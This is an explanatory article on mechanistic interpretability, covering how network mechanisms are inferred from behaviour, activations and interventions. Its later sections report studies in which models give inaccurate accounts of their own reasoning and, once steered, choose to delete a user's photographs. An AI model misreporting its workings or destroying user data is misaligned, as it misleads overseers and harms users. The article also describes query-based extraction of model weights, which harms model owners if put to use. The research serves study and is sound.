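# Inferring a Neural Network's Internal Mechanisms from Its Behaviour and Activations

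## What a trained network is and what counts as its mechanism

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. People choose only the general form of the calculation, and an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers used in it. A large language model has billions of these numbers. The trained program may translate or write code very well without its makers being able to say how. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work this out from the network's outputs, the numbers it computes while running, and the effects of changing those numbers.

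Researchers were studying the internal mechanisms of neural networks before the field had its current name. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to represent a concept across many units, and to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman charted the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word.

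### Neurons, layers and the next token

The basic unit is the neuron. It receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function $\sigma$:

$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A common choice of $\sigma$, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 0.5 and −3 and a constant of 1 outputs 2 when its inputs are 2 and 0. When its inputs are 2 and 1, the sum is −1, so it outputs 0. The weights and the constant are part of the program and stay fixed after training. The output $a$, called the neuron's activation, is an intermediate result of one run and varies with the input. Researchers also use "activation" for any other number the network computes on the way to its output. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs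 to the next.

Most language models have a more particular design, the transformer. Text enters as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and revises these vectors layer by layer. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and then a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add to the vector instead of overwriting it. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, who leave out a rescaling step for simplicity, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

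$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once the attention heads have made their addition. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a total, they can ask how much each component put into it. They cannot treat the contributions as independent, though, since each component computes its own from whatever the earlier ones have added.

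An attention head uses three sets of weights to turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the results into shares that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet". A head whose query at "cabinet" best matches the key at "keys" will bring information from "keys" to "cabinet", possibly including that the noun is plural. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In this example, a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. To produce a longer text, the program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again.

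### What people choose and what training settles

A language model trains on existing text, where the right continuation is already on the page. At each position a score, the loss, measures how badly the model predicted the token that in fact came next. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The weights start out random. Gradient descent then improves them in small steps:

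$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. For each weight, the gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many times.

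Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) lists what people specify in advance: the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, their activation functions and connections, the loss, and the learning algorithm with its settings. People also choose the data, but nothing on the list refers to plural nouns. The loss in the example depends only on the final probabilities, so any internal steps that produce the same probabilities score equally well.

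Anyone who holds the model can inspect all of this, which gives them more access than a biologist has to a brain. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that experimenters can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value, and conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. Kästner and Crook do call trained networks opaque, by which they mean that people lack knowledge of the elements that matter for explaining the system. Recording every number would not supply that knowledge.

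Researchers can collect four kinds of evidence about a trained network. The easiest to collect is the output it produces for a given text. Researchers can also record activations, and they often train a small second model, called a probe, to predict some property from them, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural. The third kind is the weights. Together with the architecture, they determine what the network would compute for any input, but there are far too many of them for anyone to work this out by reading them. Finally, researchers can intervene on the network and see whether the output changes. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to an average. In activation patching, they replace an activation with the one the network had on a different input. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for work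 that both engages with the internals and uses interventions to support causal claims. Training a probe does not qualify by itself, but it can be part of such work if researchers also alter the network along the direction the probe found.

### What makes something a mechanism

Biologists and philosophers of biology used the word "mechanism" before interpretability researchers did. The definition that philosophers cite most, from *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), is "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting state to a finishing one. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. When one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules of a neurotransmitter, which diffuse across the gap between the cells, bind to receptors on the far side and change the second cell's voltage. Releasing,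 diffusing, binding and changing the voltage are all activities. If someone draws a mechanism as A→B→C, the activities are the arrows, and for Machamer and colleagues, the explanation is incomplete if nobody can say what activity an arrow stands for. By this standard, a list of the attention heads that matter for choosing "are" would be incomplete, because it would name the entities but not their activities.

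Their definition also ties a part's function to what it contributes to a mechanism. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping is what it contributes to circulation. Likewise, an attention head has a function only as part of some mechanism, and it could have different functions in different mechanisms.

Machamer and colleagues based their account on neurobiology and molecular biology and left open how far it extends. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies it to neural networks. In a network that classifies images, the input picture is part of the starting conditions and the list of class probabilities is the end state. The network's components turn one into the other, and do so the same way each time under the same conditions. The account is harder to apply to the parts themselves, because a neuron in a program is a step in a calculation rather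 than a physical thing like a receptor. Rabiza assumes that such neurons are abstractions of components in the underlying hardware, and grants that the matter deserves a longer discussion. This question makes little difference to the experiments, because an experimenter can change an activation and observe the consequences without settling it.

Philosophers who study mechanisms have mostly declined to give necessary and sufficient conditions for what counts as a mechanism, and instead describe how scientists use the word, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*. These descriptions share the idea that a mechanism has parts that each do something and are organised so that together they produce some behaviour. Interpretability researchers often describe a mechanism in this sense as a circuit, which is a selection of the network's components and the connections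 between them.

The philosopher William Bechtel's motto for the search for mechanisms is to look down, around and up. *The visual Brain in Context*, a 2007 commentary on his paper, explains these directions with examples from the study of vision. Looking down means breaking a system into parts and finding out what each does. Looking around means asking how the parts affect one another. The commentary cites experiments in which a touch on the hand raised activity in a brain area scientists had thought purely visual, which no one could have predicted from a list of separate parts. Looking up means studying the system's surroundings. For a language model, one would look down at heads and neurons, around at what passes between them, and up at the prompts it receives and the text it was trained on.

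A mechanism is always the mechanism of some behaviour, so someone has to pin down that behaviour before there is anything to explain. Many descriptions of the field nevertheless set "mechanistic" study of the inside against "behavioural" study of the outside, a contrast that Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call "at best, misleading". They accept the usual reason for it, which is that many algorithms can solve the same task, so success at the task does not show which one a network uses. But even the effects of ablation and patching are typically measured in the network's output. And well-chosen tests of behaviour, on edge cases or on the pattern of a model's mistakes, can favour one hypothesis about the inside over another.

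Kästner and Crook describe a case that supports this. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Researchers discovered this error from the model's behaviour, and explained it by finding neurons inside the model that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. Showing that the label was the part of the picture that mattered had not explained the error. Barez and colleagues distinguish behavioural study from the study of mechanism, and define behavioural study as the study of input and output pairs on a finite set of tests. This distinction is a harmless way to label kinds of evidence, and would mislead only if it suggested that evidence from outputs has no bearing on mechanism.

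### Three levels of explanation

"How does it work?" can call for different sorts of answer. In 1982 David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds because the bill should not depend on the order of the items, and because buying an item and then returning it should cost nothing. The middle level is the algorithm and the way the machine represents numbers. For example, it may use decimal digits and add them column by column from the right, carrying when a column exceeds nine. A register that used binary digits and a different routine would print the same receipt. The bottom level is the physical material, such as cogs or transistors. The same algorithm can be carried out in different materials, as when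 a child adds with pencil and paper.

For the sentence about the keys, the top level is that the verb agrees with its subject. One algorithm for this finds the grammatical subject and carries its number forward to the verb. A cruder one takes the number of the first noun, and both give "are". The material is, strictly speaking, the computer chips, but interpretability researchers generally treat the weights and neurons as the material, since different sets of weights could carry out the same algorithm.

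Marr's levels are different questions about the same device, not a scale from large parts to small ones. Williams and colleagues stress that mechanisms also nest by size. For example, a nerve cell's firing is a single step in one mechanism, but it also has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Neither description is more mechanistic than the other, and which one a researcher needs depends on what the explanation is for.

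### A ladder of claims

Even with a definition of a mechanism, a researcher still has to judge whether the evidence establishes one or only something weaker. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) divide this judgement into steps, drawing on decades of similar problems in neuroscience. One can read the steps as a series of claims, each stronger than the last and each needing its own evidence. They argue for their proposal from cases, but do not test whether researchers who follow it make fewer mistakes.

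Findings about a network's mechanism depend on how they are measured. The results of activation patching, for example, can change with how the experimenter alters the input and which score measures the effect. Someone who studies "The keys to the cabinet" might patch in activations from "The key to the cabinet" or from unrelated text, and might track the probability of "are" or its margin over "is". It is worth checking whether a result holds across these choices before interpreting it.

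Researchers must also choose whether to describe single neurons, attention heads, patterns across many neurons, or features, which are properties that they take the network to encode. Hu and colleagues want researchers to treat this choice as a hypothesis rather than settle on whichever of these the method happened to reveal. They note that in the prefrontal cortex, information about a task can still be read from the population of cells after an analyst leaves out those that respond selectively to it, so a study of single cells could miss that information. In some image networks, however, changing single, easily interpreted neurons does alter the output.

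A network can contain information that it doesn't use. In human vision, analysts can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see. Language networks likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. A probe that decodes "plural" from a layer with perfect accuracy shows that the layer contains that information. To show that the network uses it to choose the verb form, researchers have to remove or change the information and observe that the verb changes.

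If such an experiment works, it shows that a component is causally relevant, but not what causal role it plays. When experimenters briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers. The sudden loss had thrown other circuits off balance, so its immediate effect was a poor guide to what the region does. Similarly, removing an attention head might lower the probability of "are" because the head carries the subject's number, because it locates the subject, or because it keeps the inputs of later layers within their normal range. These explanations lead to different predictions. If the head carries number, patching in its activation from the singular sentence should push the model towards "is" without much affecting, for example, its choice between "are" and "were".

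A researcher can know what each part does without knowing how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay. Neurons in both halves of the brain showed preparatory activity. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the course it had been on. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Either half could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which the first experiment alone could not have established. Similarly, if two attention heads both carry the information that a noun is plural, one may pass it to the other, or each may serve as a backup. A researcher can tell which by disturbing one head and measuring the other.

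The last step is to ask what stays constant across other sentences, later stages of training, larger models and different random starting weights. The evidence so far is that a circuit's algorithm can remain fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that carry it out change. Similarly, the individual features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from activations may differ from one training run of the autoencoder to the next, while the broader regions of activation space they occupy recur. Such results can make researchers reconsider what to describe, because an explanation in terms of one head may hold for only one copy of the model. For that reason Hu and colleagues call their scheme recursive and warn against using it as a checklist. A single study may use only some of the steps, in any order.

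## What input and output alone can reveal

Outsiders can get little evidence about many commercial models except their outputs. How much outputs reveal about a mechanism depends on which inputs the experimenter can try and what they already know about the kind of system they are testing. An example small enough to work by hand illustrates both points.

### Two networks that agree on four inputs

Suppose that two inputs, $x$ and $y$, can each be off (0) or on (1), and that the task is to output 1 when exactly one of them is on. Two networks, each with two hidden neurons, both do this:

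$$A(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

$$B(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y-x)$$

In Network A, the first neuron adds up the inputs, the second computes by how much the total exceeds one, and the output is the total minus twice that excess. In Network B, one neuron is active when $x$ is larger and the other when $y$ is larger, and the output is the size of the difference between $x$ and $y$.

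| Input $(x, y)$ | A: hidden neurons | A: output | B: hidden neurons | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Testing a network on only the four on/off inputs gives no evidence for counting over comparing. An experimenter who can set both inputs to one half can tell the networks apart from a single output, since A gives 1 and B gives 0. Someone who can read the hidden neurons can tell them apart using an on/off input, since at (1, 1) the hidden neurons of A hold 2 and 1, while those of B both hold 0. Ablating the second hidden neuron, by setting it to zero, also distinguishes the networks. A then goes wrong only at (1, 1), where it outputs 2, and B goes wrong only at (0, 1), where it outputs 0.

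The half-on input provides behavioural evidence, but it lies outside the task. People who can only type text into a language model cannot run an equivalent test, because there is no token halfway between "key" and "keys". They are limited in the same way as an experimenter who has only the on/off inputs, although they have far more inputs to choose from.

### Three arguments that behaviour is not enough

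Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, studied this problem in 1956 in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input symbol moves the machine to its next state, and the state determines the output. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, another machine would give the same results in that experiment but different results in some other one. For example, until somebody enters the right combination, a combination lock behaves just like a dummy lock that never opens.

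But Moore also proved that a long enough experiment identifies a machine completely, apart from the names of its states, if the experimenter knows the number of states, the machine can get from any state to any other, and no two states behave alike. Identification fails in the general case because there is no limit on which machines are possible.

John Anderson, a psychologist, reached a related conclusion in 1978, in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*. Psychologists were then debating whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as something like sentences. Anderson argued that behavioural data could not decide this, because a theory of one kind can imitate a theory of the other. Suppose a theory encodes the stimulus with a function $E$, transforms the result with a process $P$ and reads off a response with $D$. Take any reversible translation $f$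 from pictures into descriptions. A rival theory can encode with $f \circ E$, transform with $f \circ P \circ f^{-1}$ and respond with $D \circ f^{-1}$. The translations cancel:

$$(D \circ f^{-1}) \circ (f \circ P \circ f^{-1}) \circ (f \circ E) = D \circ P \circ E$$

Both theories therefore predict the same response to every stimulus. The construction requires $f$ to preserve every distinction the original representation makes. Anderson allowed that physiological evidence might distinguish the two theories even though behaviour could not. Critics objected that the rival theory could be absurdly roundabout, since it has to translate back and forth at every step, and that this should affect how long people take to respond.

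A neural network's weights can absorb a translation between hidden representations, so the translation needs no extra computation. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed this for two-layer networks without a ReLU, which compute $\hat{y} = W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, the weights $W_2Q^{-1}$ and $QW_1$ give exactly the same outputs, while the hidden activations change from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$. To show how much freedom this leaves, they chose weights that perfectly solve a task about items in a hierarchy, but for which the items' hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant.

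Behaviour restricts a network's internal representations more tightly if the network must also keep working when small random errors affect its weights. Braun and colleagues proved that the similarities between its hidden representations of different items must then reflect the task, and their simulations of non-linear networks gave consistent results. Requiring the network to tolerate noisy inputs or to be accurate on new examples does not impose this restriction. A researcher who knows that a network tolerates such errors in its weights can therefore infer more about its representations than good performance alone would support.

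In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to a certain length. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine looks up a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It could reply sensibly throughout any conversation of that length, yet Block judged it no more intelligent than a toaster. If he is right, whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its answers, which a conversation cannot show.

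Nobody could build Block's machine, because its table would be too large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ strings of just 20 tokens, and if only one in $10^{40}$ of them made sense, the table would still need $10^{54}$ entries. A network with a few hundred billion weights cannot store that many, so when it answers sensibly across a wide range of new questions, it cannot be using a complete table. It could still use partial tables, such as memorised answers to common questions. Block's point about the concept of intelligence still stands, but in practice, knowing a network's size allows stronger inferences from its behaviour, as does knowing Moore's limit on the number of states.

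### Recovering the weights from queries

If the experimenter knows enough about the system in advance, outputs can reveal nearly everything about it. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that queries alone can often recover the architecture, weights and biases of a ReLU network. Their method uses the fact that a ReLU neuron outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs. The whole network is therefore linear until a neuron switches between the two, which puts a fold in the network's output.

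In Network A, for example, when $y$ is held at 0 and $x$ increases from below zero, the output stays at 0 until $x$ reaches 0, rises with slope 1 until $x$ reaches 1, and then falls with slope −1. The two folds indicate two hidden neurons, each of which switches at its fold. The slope changes by +1 at the first fold and −2 at the second, and these are the weights that connect the hidden neurons to the output. Repeating the procedure in other directions shows that the folds lie along the lines $x+y=0$ and $x+y=1$, which gives the incoming weights.

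In a deeper network, folds from the first layer are straight, or flat when there are more than two inputs. Folds from later layers bend where they cross a fold from an earlier layer, because a neuron that feeds into the later one switches on or off there. The size of the bend gives the weight between the two neurons. The algorithm therefore searches along random lines for points on folds, checks which folds stay straight, uses these to reconstruct the first layer, and then works through the later layers in order.

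Input and output alone cannot reveal everything about a network. Reordering the neurons within a layer does not change the output, and neither does doubling all the weights into a neuron, along with its bias, and halving the weights out of it. These changes do not affect the mechanism either, so it does no harm that we cannot detect them.

Rolnick and Körding tested the method on untrained networks, networks trained to classify handwritten digits and networks trained to memorise 1,000 random points. These networks were small, often with ten neurons to a layer. The method recovered the first layer of networks with two or more hidden layers very accurately, and the number of queries it needed grew in proportion to the number of neurons in that layer. It also recovered most of the second layer of two-layer networks, but a few weights there had no detectable effect on the output. For example,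 if two connected neurons are never active at the same time, a small change to the weight between them doesn't change the output. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov applied ideas from code-breaking to the same folds in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They extracted a digit classifier with 100,000 weights in about three million queries, and their copy agreed with the original on every input to within $2^{-25}$.

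These results hold only if the experimenter can submit any input, including ones unlike anything in the training data, and get back precise numbers. Rolnick and Körding note that adding noise to the outputs defeats the method. The network's activation functions must also be piecewise linear, and the folds of connected neurons must cross somewhere. The proof excludes coincidences that have zero probability if the weights are random. Network B is one such coincidence because both its neurons switch along the line $x=y$, so an algorithm that counted folds would find one neuron instead of two.

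The most important condition is knowing that the box contains a ReLU network. A program that stored a list of flat regions and looked up which one an input fell into would produce the same folds without any neurons. The result is therefore consistent with Moore and Anderson, and is the counterpart of Moore's positive theorem for a different class of machine.

Transformers that take text as input satisfy few of these conditions, though outsiders have recovered parts of them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used the public interfaces of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, to recover the matrix that turns each model's final vector into token scores, up to symmetries that leave the outputs unchanged. This cost less than 20 dollars. They learned that the vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 entries, but did not learn how earlier layers compute them.

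Even a complete set of weights is only the starting point for interpretability research. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) considers applying Marr's levels to a trained network without interpreting it. The only answer to "what are the representations?" would be "the vectors", and the only answer to "what is the algorithm?" would be "the forward pass", the whole calculation from input to output. Both answers are true of every network, so they don't explain how a particular one works. The recovered weights of Network A, for example, are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1 and −2. Someone still has to notice that a network with these weights counts. That takes a minute with eight weights, but nobody knows how to do it in general for a network with billions.

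### Equal scores, different insides

Experimenters often have only a network's score on a test, and rarely its whole input-output function. Two studies from late 2026 measured how much networks with similar scores can differ.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) begins with two small systems built from noisy units that each turn on or off with some probability. In one system the units feed back into each other, and in the other they form a one-way chain. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, every result has the same probability in both systems, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. If the experimenter records one interior unit, the expected evidence reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces that to about four trials.

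They connect these figures with a general bound. Let $D^*$ be the average information per trial, under the best available experiment, that separates the true mechanism from the nearest mechanism for which a given claim is false. Anyone who wants to be sure of establishing the claim when it is true, while keeping the chance of a false assertion below $\alpha$, needs on average at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

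trials. If an experiment can only read outputs and the outputs are identical, $D^*$ is zero and no number of trials is enough. For a 5% chance of error the numerator is about 3, so 17 trials correspond to roughly 0.18 units of information per trial.

The example has two limits. The odds compare two systems that the experimenters had fully specified in advance, and an investigator who did not know the candidates would have far more to exclude. The match also holds only for outputs read at one chosen delay, although He and colleagues prove that every network with feedback has a one-way twin for any delay. They found that ordinary training produces internal differences too. Two training runs of one language model differed only in their random seed, but one needed a single attention head to carry the answer to a task and the other needed five. The models' accuracies were 99% and 97%.

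*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether networks develop similar internal representations if they train on the same data for long enough. Each of 20 pairs of small image networks started from identical weights. One network learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same sequence. In 16 pairs, the two networks' accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, and both were at least 97%. Mutlu compared the networks' hidden activations using a score that is 0 when two networks arrange the same images in the same way. These 16 pairs averaged 0.139. Five additional pairs trained for 50,000 shared updates, after which their difference was 0.190 and showed no sign of shrinking.

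The score does not establish that the two histories produced different algorithms. It compares the geometry of activations, which can change while the steps of a computation stay the same, as happens when someone inserts the matrix $Q$. Probes also recovered the digit about equally well from either network, given 500 examples of each digit. But the networks did behave slightly differently, with matched pairs disagreeing on about 3% of images. Since each network misclassified only about 1.5% of them, the two seem to have made mostly different mistakes. Accuracy does not show this difference because it only counts mistakes.

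### Which mistakes a network makes

Mistakes are often better evidence about mechanism than correct answers, because different methods can produce the same correct answers but make different mistakes. Natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, provides a clear example. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A network could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by following the crude rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its own words.

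In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 examples in MNLI, the standard training set for the task, that fit the crude rule and only 261 that contradict it. This gave them reason to suspect that models learn the rule, so they built a test called HANS around sentences where it fails. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" contains every word of "The actor paid the judge" but does not imply it. HANS also tests two narrower rules, that a sentence implies any unbroken stretch of its words and that it implies any complete grammatical unit within it. For each of the three rules, HANS has 5,000 examples where the rule gives the right answer and 5,000 where it gives the wrong one.

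A network that works out the grammar should do well on both halves, and one that guesses should get about 50% on both. A network that follows the rule should be almost perfect on one half and almost always wrong on the other. All four models in the study came close to this last pattern, mostly scoring below 10% on examples where the rules fail. One of them was BERT, then among the best language models, which had done well on the ordinary test. Unfamiliar vocabulary is an unlikely explanation for the low scores, because the researchers used only verbs that had appeared at least 50 times in the training set in each relevant construction.

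The results show that these models did not consistently use grammar to solve the task, but they are less decisive about what the models did instead. BERT scored 0% when the two sentences swapped subject and object but 39% when the first sentence had a joint subject, as in "The actor and the doctor saw the artist". A single rule about shared words would have failed equally on both. The errors also don't show that BERT lacked the relevant knowledge, since other tests had found that it could match verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues attributed much of the failure to the training set, and found that adding examples like those in HANS reduced the errors.

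Error patterns can also reveal internal differences between networks that ordinary test scores do not show. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on the same data. The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but between 0% and 66.2% on the HANS examples that swap subject and object. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), sorting these copies by their HANS errors gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by region of weight space. A region here is a set of good solutions separated from the others by weights that perform worse.

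For HANS, the researchers got their hypotheses from the training data, but hypotheses can also come from the training objective. Language models learn to predict the next token of mostly human text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that this should affect how well models perform even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. They predicted that models would do better when the task is common in Internet text, when the correct answer is probable text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable text.

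One test used a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A program that moved each letter back would decode every message equally well, whatever it meant. GPT-4's accuracy was 51% when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. The size of the shift also mattered. Shifts of 13 are over 100 times as common online as shifts of 12, and GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not having been planned from the beginning when the shift was 13. With a shift of 12, it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English, as one would expect if GPT-4 falls back on likely text when its decoding is unreliable. Similarly, GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply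 by 7/5 and add 31.

These experiments count against the hypothesis that GPT-4 applied the cipher rule reliably to each letter. They don't identify the mechanism it used, and sensitivity to probability could enter at several points. The researchers also based their argument only on next-word prediction, leaving out the later training stage that teaches a model to follow instructions.

The same group repeated some of the tests on o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. Its scores on common and rare versions of the tasks were nearly the same, possibly because it got almost everything right. When the researchers made the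 problems harder, the gap between common and rare versions reappeared in sorting and in the cipher. The versions also differed in how much reasoning o1 used. For acronyms, it scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but used far more tokens on the rare one. Psychologists similarly use reaction times when their subjects make too few mistakes to analyse.

The pattern also appeared outside OpenAI's models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which both GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B decoded shifts of 1, 3 and 13 well and other shifts less well. These models are all at least two years old, so their scores are no guide to what current models can do. The method of inference still applies, but it needs mistakes or some other sign of difficulty, and stronger models show fewer of these on any fixed test.

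### Asking the model

A language model can be asked how it got its answer, but its reply is another output and has to be explained just as the original answer does. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the answer must end in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model instead described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and add the tens.

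The mismatch arises because the model learned to describe addition by predicting training text, which is full of people explaining how to carry the 1. It learned to add through adjustments to its weights that no text describes. This is a single example, and the tracing method has gaps, but it shows that a correct answer followed by a plausible explanation does not establish that the explanation is true.

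Collecting more explanations would not settle the matter. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation after the answer, and nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever led to the answer. Suppose a hint in the prompt changes a model's answer, but the explanation never mentions the hint. The transcript would be the same whether the computation behind the explanation made no use of the hint or used it without naming it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore proposes examining the network itself to see whether the model's decision and its report about the decision share computational structure.

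Other researchers alter the model's activations so that they know what a correct report would be. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models that a "thought" might be artificially inserted, and on some trials added a vector representing a concept, such as text in capital letters. When the vector was added at the right layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the insertion and named the concept about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of about zero, and cites later work in which a little extra training raised detection in other models to as much as 95.5%.

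A model could pass this test by detecting only that something is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, two public-weight models that had passed the original test, often classified these trials as insertions too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues concluded that passing the original test does not establish introspection, not that the models lack it. They could not run their version on the Claude models that Lindsey had used.

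In experiments that asked a model to predict labels computed from its own activations, simple classifiers predicted the labels as well as the model did. The classifiers saw only the input text, in the form in which it enters the network. An outsider with the same text could therefore have matched the model, so its success was not evidence of special access to its own states.

Some results suggest the opposite. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models do have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their dispositions to respond in particular ways, on tests designed to rule out inference from outside. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes through an internal route rather than through text the model has already written, and draws on a representation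 of the state itself. It concludes that models meet these conditions in a functional sense on its task, in which the researchers vary where in a fixed text they alter the activations. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, which seems right. The studies use different models, tasks and standards for what counts as introspection.

A model may fail to report information that is present in its activations and affects what it does. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) used a direction in activation space that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other unpleasant states. Ferrara added this direction to the activations of three open-weight models while they performed neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. Because the addition also altered what the models wrote, Ferrara included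 a control condition in which each model saw its altered text without the added direction. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, named pain in none of 2,880 trials, and the two smaller ones almost never named it more often than the text alone would explain.

Yet a probe on the activations just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. Adding the pain direction also changed what the models did. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it chose deletion 80% to 83% of the time with the pain direction added, compared with 16% to 29% with the sadness direction. After a little extra training, the two smaller models learned to report the state correctly on every new task. These results show that a model's failure to mention a state is poor evidence that the state is absent or has no effect, though they don't bear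 on whether the models feel anything.

A model's correct report about itself can also be less impressive than it looks. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave nine short sentences to OLMo 3, a model whose developers have published its weights from every stage of training. They disturbed the model's activations on one sentence and asked it which one. The fully trained version with 32 billion weights was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a probe could already find the disturbed sentence with 98.3% accuracy early in training, when the model's own answers were still at chance. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time.

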